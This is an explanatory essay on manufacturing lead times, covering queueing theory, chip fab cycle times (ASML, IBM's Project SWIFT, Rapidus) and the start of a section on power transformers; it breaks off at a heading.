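# Process time and waiting time in industrial lead times

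## What makes up a delivery time

Lead time is the calendar time from placing an order to receiving the product. Manufacturers quote it as a single number, such as a few months for a batch of chips or several years for a power transformer. That number combines the time spent working on the product, the time spent waiting behind other customers and, when demand exceeds what existing factories can make, the time spent waiting for new capacity. Separating these durations helps in estimating how fast industry could deliver under pressure, as in a war or an investment boom, because money and good planning can almost eliminate some of them but barely shorten others.

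The Dutch company ASML builds machines that use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) to print the finest patterns on advanced chips. According to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*, more than a year passes between order and delivery. Until recently, ASML took about 22 weeks to build and test a machine. Those 22 weeks are the *cycle time*, which runs from the start of work in the factory to the finished product. The remaining 30 weeks or more are mainly *order queue*, the wait before work on the order starts.

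Thirty weeks is a low estimate. By July 2026 ASML had sold nearly all the EUV machines it planned to make in 2027, so a chipmaker that ordered then, with no earlier claim, would probably have received a machine in 2028. That is a delivery time of about 18 months, including 13 in the queue. In October, in ASML's *Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), chief executive Christophe Fouquet spoke of many orders for 2028 and of customers who already wanted to order for 2029 and even 2030. Not all of these customers are being delayed. A chipmaker whose building will be ready in 2029 wants the machine then, and orders early to hold a place. The quoted figure includes the time added by such early orders as well as real waiting.

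Cycle time can be divided further into raw process time and in-factory queue. *Raw process time* is how long one product would take to go through every step with today's methods if it never waited. The *in-factory queue* is the time a part-finished product spends waiting between steps. Factory managers divide cycle time by raw process time and call the result the *X-factor*. At an X-factor of 3, a product spends two-thirds of its time in the factory waiting. ASML's X-factor is hard to judge from outside, but its plans give a hint. The company plans to cut the 22 weeks to 15 or 16, and its finance chief, Roger Dassen, sees room for shorter test protocols at the same quality. If that works, at least six of the 22 weeks were not physically necessary.

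Parts bought from other firms have their own lead times. According to *Supply chain geometry*, an unofficial online guide to the chip industry, an EUV machine has roughly 100,000 parts, and ASML makes about 15% of them itself. The German optics maker Zeiss supplies the mirrors, and those for the newest model, called High-NA, take months to machine, according to Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output*. If a manufacturer buys such parts before it has firm orders, its customers don't have to wait those months. If it can't, they do, and the part with the longest lead time determines the delivery date. Patel (2026), in *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion*, reported two-year lead times for bushings, the insulated sleeves that carry a conductor through the wall of a transformer's tank, so a transformer maker with no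 bushings in stock would quote two years even if it had no other orders.

Transport and installation come next. *Supply chain geometry* reports that 250 engineers spend six months installing each EUV machine. The source is weak and the figure is rough, but a chipmaker who measures the time from the order to the first useful wafer has to add an installation period of that kind.

None of this includes *expansion time*, which runs from the decision to add capacity to the first sellable output from it. ASML expects to ship about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. It plans 30% more capacity for 2027 and hopes for another 30% in 2028, which would mean about 85 machines and then 110. Fouquet said in October that even this would not meet demand. Expansion time matters only when a buyer, or all buyers together, want more than existing plans provide. A chipmaker that wants one machine sooner needs only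 a better place in the line. The length of expansion time also depends on what is missing. ASML needs no new clean rooms for the planned increases, only better use of the ones it has, according to Statement Dog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript and summary of the company's July results call. A company that has run out of buildings has to build more first.

### Backlog divided by output

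The length of a line follows from a relation that J. D. C. Little documented in 1961:

backlog = throughput × lead time

*Backlog* is the number of units ordered but not yet delivered, and *throughput* is the number of units finished per unit of time. Everything ahead of a new order has to ship first, and it ships at the throughput rate, so the wait is the backlog divided by the throughput. This relation, called Little's law, holds for long-run averages, whatever the product and however irregularly orders arrive.

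The same relation holds inside the factory, with units in progress in place of backlog and cycle time in place of lead time. *FabTime Wafer Fab Cycle Time Tutorial and Queueing Formula Examples* (Chance and Robinson, 2000) gives the example of a chip factory that can process 500 wafers a week. Each wafer spends two weeks there when 1,000 are inside and three weeks when 1,500 are, but output stays at 500 a week. For ASML, 65 machines a year at 22 weeks each means 27 or 28 are under construction at any time. If that number stays fixed and the cycle time falls to 15 or 16 weeks, output rises to around 90 a year, a little more than the company plans for 2027. Faster assembly therefore also adds capacity, as long as Zeiss and the other suppliers keep up.

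A hypothetical factory produces 50 units a year and has a backlog of 125. Each unit takes four months of work and never waits between steps. A new customer waits 125 ÷ 50 = 2.5 years. About 17 of the backlogged units are in production (50 a year for a third of a year), and work on the other 108 has not started. Of the customer's 30 months, 26 pass before anyone starts work on the order.

Suppose customers order 75 units a year from this factory and it still makes 50. The backlog then grows by 25 units a year, and the quoted lead time grows by six months a year, although the work has not changed. Something like this seems to have happened with transformers. In the United States, the wait went from months in 2020 to between two and four years in 2024, according to NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers to Ensure Reliability* (2024), a draft report from an advisory council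 to the US government. The trade fair CWIEME Berlin gives lead times for large power transformers of up to 60 months in North America and Europe, and about 12 months in the Asia-Pacific region. Designs and test rules differ between regions, but those differences are unlikely to add four years of work.

### Why products wait inside a factory

The order queue in the invented factory exists because customers ordered more than the plant could make. Queues inside a factory can form without excess demand, even at machines that stand idle for part of every day, because the flow of work is irregular.

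Chance and Robinson give the example of a machine that processes one batch in 15 minutes. If a batch arrives exactly every 15 minutes, no batch waits and the machine never stops. If the previous step is instead a furnace that releases four batches together once an hour, the machine has the same amount of work, but the batches wait 0, 15, 30 and 45 minutes, or 22.5 on average. Breakdowns, changeovers and rework have a similar effect. The losses do not cancel out, because a machine that idles for five minutes when a batch is late cannot use those minutes later, when several batches arrive close together.

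The mathematician John Kingman published an approximation for the resulting wait in 1961, and *Cycle Time Formula Revisited* (2019), an article from the Project Production Institute, uses it for the queueing part of cycle time. For a single machine it reads:

average wait ≈ variability × u/(1 − u) × process time

Here u is *utilization*, the share of available machine time in use. Variability is the average of two numbers, one for the gaps between arrivals and one for the process times. Each is the standard deviation divided by the mean, then squared. Variability is 0 when arrivals and process times are perfectly regular, and 1 when arrivals are purely random and process times vary just as much relative to their mean.

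With variability at 1, the wait is 4 times the process time at 80% utilization, 9 times at 90%, 19 times at 95% and 99 times at 99%. A step with one day of work therefore takes five days at 80% utilization and twenty at 95%. The wait rises this steeply because the denominator is the machine's share of spare time. A machine can only work off a queue in its spare time, which falls from 20% to 5% as utilization rises from 80% to 95%.

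Factories try to stay on the gentler part of this curve. Chance and Robinson report that planners in chip factories typically leave about 15% idle time on every group of machines. In their illustration, a factory with low variability can run at about 80% of its theoretical capacity and keep its X-factor at 3, while one with high variability can run at only about 45%. Reducing variability therefore makes a factory faster without new machines, and close observation is often enough to find ways to do it. Krupka, in *Time as a Primary System Metric*, describes a manager who was about to buy a second, very expensive machine because the queue at the first had become unbearable. The cause was a worker who saved up the output of two production lines to carry it over in fewer trips. Changing that worker's schedule saved the factory a million dollars.

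### Why firms run full anyway

A machine costs about the same whether it runs or stands idle. Running it at 95% utilization instead of 80% spreads that cost over 19% more units, but customers do most of the extra waiting that results. Krupka puts the economically sensible level at around 80% and warns that a firm that adds capacity purely for speed can end up with higher costs.

*Factory Physics for Managers* (Pound, Bell and Spearman, 2014) illustrates the trade-off between output and lead time with an assembly line of ten stations, where a task takes 25 seconds on average and each station has a one-minute stoppage every hour. If parts move in step, one at a time, and every stoppage halts the whole line, a 12-hour shift yields about 1,200 parts. If parts can pile up between stations, each station can keep working while its neighbour is stopped, and the shift yields about 1,700, or 41% more.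 But the time a part takes to get through the line rises from 5 minutes to 25 with five parts at each station, and to 75 with fifteen. Toyota chose the line with less output, scheduling ten hours of production into a twelve-hour slot and paying for the unused capacity, because stoppages that halted the whole line made people remove their causes.

A manufacturer can benefit from a queue of orders. The invented factory has 125 units on order, so it could run at full capacity for a year without a new order and still have 75 left to build. A rival that doubled its plant to clear its queue would lack that protection if demand fell. A sole supplier with a long queue can also charge more. ASML, for example, will raise prices from 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML struggling to keep up with demand for chipmaking equipment*.

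Rajan Suri, an engineer at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thinks firms let too much work wait in queues. Queues tie up money in half-finished goods and lead to rework and the chasing of late orders, so in Suri's view shorter lead times often lower costs too. UW–Madison's *Why Focusing on Lead Time, Not Just Efficiency and Cost* describes RenewAire, a maker of ventilation systems that cut its lead times and grew its revenue by 140% in five years. This is a single success story, and the university sells courses in the method. The argument is strongest where customers can switch suppliers, which buyers of EUV machines cannot do.

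### One unit or fifty

A buyer with unlimited money and very fast planning could outbid every other customer, compare all suppliers in an afternoon, redesign a part overnight and reschedule a factory every minute, but it could not make heat pass through a given piece of steel any faster. An advanced AI system with a large budget would be such a buyer, and the value of its speed of thought also bears on forecasts of economic growth.

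At the invented factory, this buyer pays to go first. The factory starts a new unit about once a week, so it starts the buyer's unit almost at once and finishes it in four months instead of thirty. The buyer can skip the 26-month order queue because work hasn't started on any of the orders in it. At real factories, customers can sometimes buy a future place in the schedule before they make a firm order (a *slot reservation*), and chip factories let a favoured batch (a *hot lot*) go ahead of the others at every machine.

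If the buyer instead orders 50 units and takes every production start in the plant, the first unit still arrives after four months. The plant starts about one unit a week, so work on the fiftieth begins almost a year after work on the first, and it arrives after about 16 months.

| Position of the buyer | First unit | Fiftieth unit |
|---|---|---|
| Last in line | 30 months | 42 months |
| First in line, with every new start | 4 months | 16 months |
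| The same, and takes over the 17 units already in work | about a week | 12 months |

The last row applies only to standard products. A half-built transformer for someone else's substation may be of no use to the buyer.

Priority gets the first unit delivered sooner, but throughput still limits how many units can be delivered. Priority adds no capacity, so other customers wait longer. In the invented factory, everyone whose unit had not been started waits an extra year. Chance and Robinson calculate a milder case, in which a machine can process 12 batches an hour and receives 10 an hour, one of them urgent. The urgent batch takes 9.5 minutes on average and the ordinary ones take 32, while the average over all batches is 30 minutes, the same as without priorities. Even the urgent batch waits a little, because the machine first finishes whatever it is working on. As the share of urgent batches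 grows, the time for ordinary ones rises more and more steeply.

To get past the limit on quantity, the buyer has to add capacity, and expansion time matters only in that case. Suppose a second, identical plant needs three years from decision to first unit. By then the buyer, who holds every slot in the old plant, has already received about 134 units, so the second plant comes too late to help with a smaller order. An order of 500 units would take more than ten years with the old plant alone, under seven with the second plant, and about three years and eight months with ten new plants all begun on the first day. Spending more on additional plants could remove most of the eight months, but it wouldn't shorten the three years unless it also made construction faster.

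### Durations that more money does not shorten

Raw process time is the time that remains when there are no queues. Spending money on extra shifts, more workers or faster tools can shorten some of it. Heat flow, diffusion, chemistry or growth rates set the rest, called the *physical minimum*, which only a change to the design or process can shorten.

Thickness is the most common culprit. Heat that leaves a solid, moisture that dries out of it and atoms that spread into it all obey the same rule, up to a constant that depends on the shape:

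time ≈ thickness² ÷ diffusivity

Diffusivity is a property of the material. Cooling time increases with the square of the thickness. A slab twice as thick holds twice as much heat behind each square metre of surface, and the temperature slope that drives the heat out is half as steep. Each of these doubles the cooling time, so together they quadruple it. A part ten times as thick takes a hundred times as long to cool. Colder air or water at the surface speeds cooling up to a point, but large temperature differences inside a solid can crack it. A designer can shorten the cooling time more by making sections thinner or adding channels that carry coolant into the middle.

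Heating speeds up chemical reactions. Their rate grows as exp(−E/RT), where T is the absolute temperature, R the gas constant and E the energy barrier that molecules have to cross. With a barrier of 50 kilojoules per mole, a reaction runs about twice as fast at 35°C as at 25°C. Heating also speeds up reactions that spoil the product. If such a reaction has a barrier of 100 kilojoules per mole, it runs nearly four times as fast over the same ten degrees. Each further increase in temperature favours the spoiling reaction more, and at some point the time saved is no longer worth the product lost. A catalyst or a different recipe can lower the barrier for the desired reaction, but someone has to develop the new process and test it at the speed the chemistry allows.

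Chance and Robinson describe a typical furnace in a chip factory, which takes up to eight batches at a time and may run for twelve hours. A run usually takes as long for one batch as for eight, and nobody can add a batch once it has begun. Adding a second furnace doubles the output but doesn't shorten the run.

Crystal growth also has a maximum speed. To make silicon for chips, a manufacturer pulls a single crystal upward out of molten silicon at about a millimetre a minute. Silicon gives off heat as it freezes, and most of that heat has to escape through the crystal. If the operator pulls faster than the heat can leave, the crystal develops defects or stops growing as a single crystal. At a millimetre a minute, a two-metre crystal takes about 33 hours to grow, not counting melting and cooling. Using more machines increases the number of crystals produced in that time but doesn't shorten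 the time each one takes.

The length of a test depends partly on how much evidence people decide is enough, as ASML's plan to trim its protocols shows. Once they require a 1,000-hour endurance test, however, it takes six weeks, and there are physical limits on shortening it. Running ten units for 100 hours each works for failures that strike at random, but not for wear, because none of the units gets old. Testers can age a product faster by raising the temperature, but they then rely on the exponential formula above to translate the result back, and damage that appears only in the heat, or only in the cold, will mislead them.

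How much of all this adds to the lead time depends on the order of the steps. A step that needs the result of another has to come after it. A factory can't test a machine before assembling it, or assemble it before the parts exist. Independent steps can run at the same time, and then only the longest branch counts towards raw process time. Suppose the four months at the invented factory include one month for a frame and one for a core, made one after the other only out of habit. Making them at the same time would cut the raw process time to three months. The first unit would arrive a month sooner. The fiftieth would also arrive only a month sooner, after 15 months instead of 16, because the plant would still finish only 50 a year. Krupka found bigger gains in design work. Japanese carmakers let manufacturing engineers start work from preliminary drawings instead of waiting for finished ones,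 and brought out new models considerably faster than their American and European competitors.

When work runs in parallel branches, assembly has to wait for the last one to finish. *Cycle Time Formula Revisited* counts this "wait-to-match" time as a separate component. It grows quickly with the number of branches. If each part has a 95% chance of being on time, independently of the others, ten parts are all on time in 60% of cases and a hundred parts in fewer than 1%. Project managers allow for late parts by adding margins, for instance by requiring materials on site six weeks before they are used. Those weeks count toward the scheduled delivery time, and a buyer who could track every part by the hour would need far fewer of them.

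## A wafer in an advanced chip factory

Chips begin as blank discs of silicon, called wafers, which measure 300 millimetres across in modern factories. A chip factory, or *fab*, builds dozens of patterned layers on each wafer. Other plants then cut the finished wafer into chips, package them and test them. In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, put the time in the fab at about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced chips, with another six weeks for packaging and testing. The association called the total of up to 26 weeks a lead time. EmbeddedRelated, a website for electronics engineers, points out that this is a cycle time, because it leaves out the time an order spends in the queue.

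The wafer spends most of these weeks in a box in front of a machine that is busy with other wafers. The association explained the weeks by the difficulty of the work, but physics alone does not set their length.

### One loop for every layer

The blank wafer enters the fab in a sealed box with 24 others. Together they form a *lot* and normally stay together to the end. For every layer, the fab takes them through roughly the same loop. One machine cleans the wafers, another deposits a thin film of metal or insulator, and a third coats the film with light-sensitive photoresist. A lithography machine then shines ultraviolet light through a mask, a plate with the pattern for that layer, and a developer washes away part of the photoresist. Where the surface is now bare, an etching machine removes the film, or an implanter shoots in charged atoms that change how the silicon conducts. The fab then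 strips off the remaining photoresist, heats the wafers to repair the crystal, polishes them flat and measures the result.

The steps and their order vary from layer to layer. Only the lower layers, which form the transistors, need implanting. The upper layers are wiring, and each level of wires takes at least two masks, one for the wires and one for the vertical connections to the level below.

Most of these steps are short:

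| Step | Time per wafer | Time per lot of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure, fastest lithography machines | 12 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Implanting, fastest machines | 7 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Polishing | 45–60 seconds | 19–25 minutes |
| Etching | varies widely, up to an hour for the deepest holes in memory chips | up to a day in a single chamber |
| Furnace | hours | the same hours, often shared with other lots |

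The times per wafer come from the machines' hourly output. A wafer spends somewhat longer than that inside a machine, because the machine loads and aligns one wafer while it works on another.

The table also shows a kind of waiting that the X-factor doesn't measure. A wafer spends 12 seconds under the light and almost five minutes waiting for the other 24 in its lot. Fabs count those five minutes as raw process time because they treat the lot as the product. Some machines reduce this waiting by grouping several chambers around a robot arm, so a wafer can move to the next chamber before the rest of its lot has finished in the first.

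In 1975, making the MOS 6502, a processor found in many early home computers, took seven masks and about 50 steps. The trade association counted up to 1,400 steps for an advanced wafer in 2021, and Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* gives a figure of about 5,000 for 2026. Most of the difference between the 2021 and 2026 figures probably comes from counting steps differently, though the process has also become longer.

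### Days per mask layer

Because the loop repeats, managers compare fabs by *days per mask layer*, the cycle time divided by the number of masks. Robert Leachman of the University of California, Berkeley, put the average at 1 to 1.5 days in 2017 and the best fabs at 0.8. A 2010 survey found 2.5 days, and an engineer at the chip designer Qualcomm gave a figure of 1.5 to 2 in 2019. EmbeddedRelated, which collected these numbers, estimates 1 to 2 days, with the upper end more likely.

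Layer counts are harder to estimate. Chipmakers name each generation of their technology after a length in nanometres, which no longer measures anything on the chip. Industry estimates from 2016 and 2017 gave 40 to 50 masks for the 28-nanometre generation, 60 for 14 and 10 nanometres, 80 to 85 for 7 and perhaps 100 for 5. The figures for 7 and 5 nanometres assumed that fabs would continue without EUV lithography. With EUV, one exposure can replace three or four, so a current 2-nanometre wafer may well need fewer than 100 masks, and 80 is a reasonable guess.

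Eighty layers at 1.5 days each take 120 days. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) gives the same figure for typical production at 2 nanometres. The figure comes from a talk by Rapidus, a Japanese start-up that wants to compete on speed and so has a motive to make its rivals look slow. Still, 120 days is about 17 weeks, in the middle of the trade association's range.

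FabTime (2007), the software company behind Chance and Robinson's tutorial, calculates raw process time per layer by dividing cycle time, in days per mask layer, by the X-factor, which is typically 3 to 5 in chip factories. At 1.5 days per layer and an X-factor of 3, the raw process time is half a day per layer. FabTime knew of no fab that had published its own X-factor, so the table below uses typical ranges. Each cell gives the raw process time for one layer and then for 80.

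| | X-factor 3 | X-factor 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day per layer | 8 hours, 27 days | 4.8 hours, 16 days |
| 1.5 days per layer | 12 hours, 40 days | 7.2 hours, 24 days |
| 2 days per layer | 16 hours, 53 days | 9.6 hours, 32 days |

Two of the extreme combinations are unlikely because long queues raise both the X-factor and the days per layer. A fab with an X-factor of 5 probably needs close to 2 days per layer, and a fab that needs only one day probably has an X-factor near 3. That leaves roughly 8 to 12 hours of processing per layer, or 27 to 40 days for the wafer. In a 120-day cycle, the lot then waits for 80 to 93 days.

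These figures are rough, partly because fabs themselves have trouble measuring raw process time. The logged time for a step is too long if nobody is there to unload the finished lot, and almost zero if an operator enters the start and end together afterwards.

### Where the waiting comes from

Furnaces cause much of the waiting. Lots wait for a furnace to fill, then leave it together and queue at the next machine, as in Chance and Robinson's example. A simulation on EmbeddedRelated has a framed-picture factory with an oven that takes four pictures at a time. The first picture in each batch waits 15 minutes before the oven and the last waits 15 minutes after it, and every picture waits 15 minutes in total. In a fab, the batches are made up of whole lots and the furnace runs for hours.

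Buying more furnaces than the output requires shortens this wait. In another of the site's simulations, a bakery goes from two ovens to four at each baking stage and starts one every 15 minutes instead of every 30. Cycle time falls by 20 to 25 minutes, although output stays the same because another machine limits it.

Wafers also keep returning to the same machines. A jam at the lithography machines can delay the same lot on several of its 80 loops, whereas a breakdown on an ordinary assembly line delays a given product once. Lots that started later can also hold up lots that started earlier. A fab that makes many products for many customers also has to set up machines again for each product.

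Managers could avoid most of this time by running the fab less full. Suppose a fab runs at 85% utilization, leaving the usual 15% idle, and has an X-factor of 4. If we crudely treat the whole fab as a single machine, Kingman's approximation implies that utilization would have to fall to about 65% to reach an X-factor of 2. The cycle would fall from 120 days to 60, and output would fall by 23%. According to Futurum Group's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed*, an advanced wafer sells for $20,000 to $30,000. A fab that makes 25,000 wafers a month would lose $115–175 million in monthly sales unless it charged about 30% more per wafer. Many customers would pay that premium for a few of their wafers, but few would pay it for all of them.

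### What priority buys

Those few wafers travel as hot lots. FabTime (2024) distinguishes two kinds. A *front-of-the-line* lot jumps the queue but never interrupts a machine. For a *hand-carry* lot, staff hold machines idle in advance and break off set-ups, and often one person on each shift does little except move that lot along. In FabTime's experience, fabs that are good at this get a hand-carry lot through at an X-factor of about 1.2. At that X-factor, the 80-layer wafer would take 32 to 48 days instead of 120. Hand-carry lots often contain fewer than 25 wafers, which further shortens their time at machines that process one wafer at a time.

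Commodore, the computer maker that owned the fab where the 6502 was made, relied on such runs. Albert Charpentier, who led the design of the Commodore 64's chips, remembers a standard time of six to eight weeks, and two to three weeks for urgent work. The fab produced the first version of the computer's graphics chip in a little more than a week so that Commodore could show the machine at a trade fair in January 1982. A production engineer recalled that four days were possible in an emergency. Some of their colleagues remember shorter standard times, so the ratio of standard to urgent time is uncertain, but a ratio of three or more fits an X-factor that falls from 4 to a little over 1.

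Other customers wait longer as a result. In practice, front-of-the-line priority raises the average wait because it makes the flow less regular, above all at furnaces and at machines with long set-ups. In theory, as in Chance and Robinson's calculation, it leaves the average unchanged. Hand-carry lots also reduce output, because machines stand idle for them.

For these reasons, FabTime (2023) advises having no more than one or two hand-carry lots in a fab at any time. With five, they begin to interfere with one another. FabTime recommends limiting all priority lots to 5% of the wafers in the fab, down from its earlier limit of 10%, and considers zero ideal.

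If a fab always has two hand-carry lots of 25 wafers in process, and each lot takes 40 days, Little's law gives an output of about 460 wafers a year from those lots. A fab with a capacity of 25,000 wafers a month makes 300,000 a year. About 60 of the largest processors fit on one wafer, so two lots might hold 3,000, minus the defective ones. A rich buyer in a hurry can get enough chips to test a design or fill a small computer room, but not enough to fill a data centre.

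Fabs seldom publish what they charge for priority. Writing about outside contractors in FabTime's newsletter in 2024, Jayson Loewen of the sensor maker Teledyne MEMS suggests that a customer might earn priority by ordering months ahead, making the order impossible to cancel, and promising to pay in full if the material arrives late. The promise matters because contractors have held machines idle for customers who then failed to deliver. An early, reliable forecast of when the work will arrive is useful to the factory and costs the customer little.

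Some chipmakers avoid the need for priority by keeping half-made stock. Pericom Semiconductor designed several products to share the same lower layers, stored wafers processed up to the point where the designs diverge, and could finish any of the products in as little as five weeks. It could deliver in three weeks or less from completed wafers that only needed packaging. This works for families of similar chips, but an entirely new design has to start from blank silicon.

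### Project SWIFT

One fab did give every wafer a short cycle time. In August 1970 William Harding took over a research group at IBM's plant in East Fishkill, New York, and told its engineers to build an automated line that would turn a bare wafer into finished circuits within a day. Chipmakers then usually needed more than a month. The line was to process about 100 wafers a day, one at a time. Harding wanted circuit designers to have chips to test the day after they handed in a design, and thought this would give IBM a large advantage over its competitors.

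The group chose a memory chip, the RAM II, that IBM was already making on the same site, so that it could compare the results. The chip needed only four masks, three for the transistors and other components and one for the wiring. A wafer took many weeks to go through the existing line but spent less than 48 hours of that time in process. If "many weeks" means at least a month, the X-factor was at least 15.

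The engineers first looked for work that existed only because of the waiting. Wafers collect dirt while they wait and need cleaning again, so the line could drop some of the cleaning if each wafer moved promptly to the next step. By removing these steps and speeding up others, the engineers cut the raw process time to less than 15 hours. Before building anything large, they rushed small wafers by hand through an improvised laboratory version of the line, and the circuits worked.

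The full line, called SWIFT, consisted of five closed sectors, each with its own clean air and all the machines for one stretch of the process. Inside a sector, a wafer passed from wet chemistry to miniature furnaces to the photoresist station. A small monorail car then took it to be exposed and afterwards to the next sector. Buffers between steps held wafers while a machine was under repair. Computers tracked every wafer by serial number. Since breakdowns were the greatest danger, the designers preferred simple parts. For example, the turntables that spread the resist had motors locked to the mains frequency, so they needed no speed controllers.

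Between mid-1974 and early 1975 the line made five continuous runs, the longest lasting 12 days. The average wafer took about 20 hours, 14 of them in process, which gives an X-factor of 1.4. Output averaged 58 wafers a day, well short of Harding's 100 but 83% of the line's capacity as built. For a line that busy, Kingman's approximation with ordinary random variation predicts nearly 70 hours of waiting, but SWIFT's wafers waited six. The formula suits a single machine better than a whole line, and 12 days is a short test, but the gap is large enough to show how much a regular flow reduces waiting. The speed did not lower quality either, as the share of working chips eventually equalled the conventional line's best.

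SWIFT took five hours per mask layer, compared with 19 at Leachman's best fabs. The comparison favors SWIFT because a modern layer involves more steps and far finer tolerances, but at five hours each, even 80 layers would take only 17 days.

The immediate reason nobody followed up was that IBM cancelled its next generation of computers in 1975. It had planned a large automated plant on the same principles to supply them. Some of the equipment went into a quick-turnaround line at East Fishkill. The details stayed inside the company for more than a decade, until *The first automated semiconductor manufacturing system in the industry* (Wu, 1988) made public an old internal report on the line.

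Much of SWIFT spread later, including automatic transport, computer control and projection lithography, but the one-day cycle did not. Cost is the most likely explanation. SWIFT made a single simple product on machines that IBM had designed for it. A fab with hundreds of steps, dozens of products and machines that cost millions each has much stronger reasons to fill every furnace and keep every machine busy. SWIFT's engineers felt the same pressure and made most of their chips on an older type of machine because it was faster, even though they had a projection machine that promised fewer defects.

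### Rapidus

Half a century later, Rapidus is trying something similar with a far more complicated chip. The company, founded in 2022, has built a factory in Chitose, Hokkaido, in which every machine at the transistor-building stage processes one wafer at a time. It plans to start mass production in 2027 and grow to 25,000 wafers a month.

Rapidus's stated targets, as van Gerven reports them, are 50 days for an ordinary 2-nanometre wafer instead of 120, and 15 days for a hot lot. The 50-day target seems to go back to a simulation that Atsuyoshi Koike, now the head of Rapidus, published in 2000. Ishimaru of Rapidus showed the results in slides for a lithography conference. Removing batch machines shortened the cycle by 40%, and using smaller lots of 13 wafers as well brought the total reduction to 60%. These reductions would shorten a 120-day cycle to 72 days and then to 48.

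In *An Investigation of Operating Methods for 0.25 Micron Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Hallas, Kim and colleagues (1996) simulated a fab with 168 machines and compared lots of 12, 24 and 48 wafers. The 12-wafer lots took longer and cost more than the 24-wafer lots because some machines needed a new set-up for every lot, and so had twice as many set-ups per wafer. Koike's result for smaller lots therefore depends on machines that can switch from one lot to the next without much delay.

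There are few results so far. In July 2025 Rapidus (2025) announced that it had begun making prototypes and was obtaining electrical measurements from them. Converge Digest reports that working transistors came 12 days after the first lot entered the fab, which is the closest thing to a measured turnaround. That is impressive, but an almost empty fab has no queues, and testing transistors doesn't require all the wiring of a finished processor. In 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*, early customers received the files they need to design chips for the process, but Rapidus had still not published a yield, the share of chips that work. The 50 and 15 days remain targets that can't be properly tested until the fab is full.

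If Rapidus succeeds, it will also have less money tied up in unfinished goods. At 25,000 wafers a month, a 120-day cycle means about 100,000 wafers are inside the fab at once, and a 50-day cycle means about 41,000. But the machines are more complex and expensive than batch machines, and some process fewer wafers per hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits*. The article also suggests that the lower throughput could lengthen production cycles, which would happen if Rapidus bought too few machines.

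TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, does not seem to plan anything like this, though it probably has the buying power to make machine builders supply it. It uses scheduling software and machine-log analysis mainly to get more wafers out of its existing equipment, which is sensible because it can sell everything it makes.

### How much of it is physics

The physical minimum can be estimated roughly by considering a lone wafer in an empty fab. At an average of three minutes each, the 1,400 steps counted by the trade association would take about three days. Twenty furnace runs of five hours would add four days, and robot moves between machines, at five minutes each, would add another five, for a total of 12 days. These averages are guesses, but if the true times are 50% longer, the total is still only 18 days. Both totals are far below 120 days and not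 far from what Rapidus hopes to achieve for hot lots.

Even the hours wafers spend in a furnace are partly a choice. A furnace full of wafers has to warm up slowly so that all of them reach the same temperature, but lamps can heat a single wafer to 1,000°C in seconds. The distances in a modern transistor are so small that engineers try to limit how far atoms spread through the silicon, since too much diffusion blurs the structure. Fabs therefore don't spend weeks waiting for diffusion.

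The order of the layers is a firmer constraint, because each layer rests on the one below. A fab can't build 80 layers at the same time, however many machines it owns. Designers can only partly get around this. Some flash memory makers, for example, build the memory cells and their control circuits in parallel on separate wafers, then bond the two together.

The physical processes require perhaps two or three weeks of a four-month cycle, but the raw process time is four to six weeks with present machines and full lots. The rest of the cycle is queueing, which fabs accept because removing it would reduce their output.

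### Slow wafers, slow learning

Cycle time also limits how fast a fab can improve. When it begins to make a new kind of chip, many fail, and engineers raise the yield by changing the process and looking at the result. Measurements along the way catch some mistakes, such as a film that is too thick, but engineers can tell whether the circuits work only when the wafer is finished and can be tested electrically. The results often help them find the cause of a failure. *Semiconductor Fabs III*, a guide to how fabs use their data, gives the example of the threshold voltage, at which a transistor switches on. If it is wrong, the fault probably lies in the thin oxide under the transistor's gate, and so with one or two particular machines.

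Engineers therefore cannot see how a change to an early step in a 120-day process affects yield until almost four months later. By then, a fab that starts 25,000 wafers a month has started some 90,000 more. If the change caused a flaw that the measurements missed, all of those wafers have it. For this reason, engineers usually try a change on a few lots first and wait for the results.

When each experiment depends on the result of the last, a 120-day cycle allows three rounds a year. A 50-day cycle would allow seven, and a 15-day cycle 24. Futurum Group says that new chips used to reach a commercial yield in three to six months and now take about a year at the leading edge. It blames larger and more complicated chips, as well as batch processing, which gives engineers fewer separate results to learn from. Rapidus wants to return to three to six months by adjusting the process after every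 wafer.

Waiting can also lower the yield directly. The longer a wafer waits, the more particles can settle on it, and its surface after ten hours differs chemically from its surface after ten minutes. Irregular waiting times therefore make experimental results harder to interpret.

Fabs can learn faster without shortening the cycle. They can try different settings on different wafers at the same time, or build only the few layers that matter for a question. To test a change in the wiring, they can take wafers from stock on which the transistors are already complete. TSMC is starting 2-nanometre production in five buildings within a year, with common settings and shared data, which may speed up its learning, according to Tom's Hardware. More buildings supply more results per round, and better analysis can reduce the number of rounds by helping engineers choose more informative experiments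 and learn more from each. Neither shortens the time it takes to finish the wafers in each round.

Giving an experimental lot priority shortens each round. If staff carry the lot through the fab by hand in 40 days, engineers can run nine rounds a year instead of three. But a fab has room for only one or two such lots, and while engineers are learning to make a new chip, they compete for those places with the customers who most urgently want prototypes.

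## A large power transformer

The factory work on a large power transformer takes about three months, but buyers in Europe and North America usually wait two to three years, and some wait longer. Most of that wait comes before manufacturing starts, whereas in a chip factory most of the waiting happens between steps.

A transformer changes the voltage of an alternating current. Grids carry electricity over long distances at high voltage to reduce losses in the lines. Transformers raise the voltage at the power station and lower it again near the customer. Inside each one, copper windings surround a core of thin steel sheets. Paper and pressboard, a dense board of wood fibre, insulate the windings, and the assembly sits in a steel tank full of oil. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Large Power Transformers and the U.S. Electric Grid* (2014) defines a large power transformer as one rated at 100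 megavolt-amperes (MVA) or more, and 100 MVA is roughly what a 100-megawatt data centre needs. These transformers weigh 100 to 400 tons and cost millions of dollars each.

### Before the factory starts

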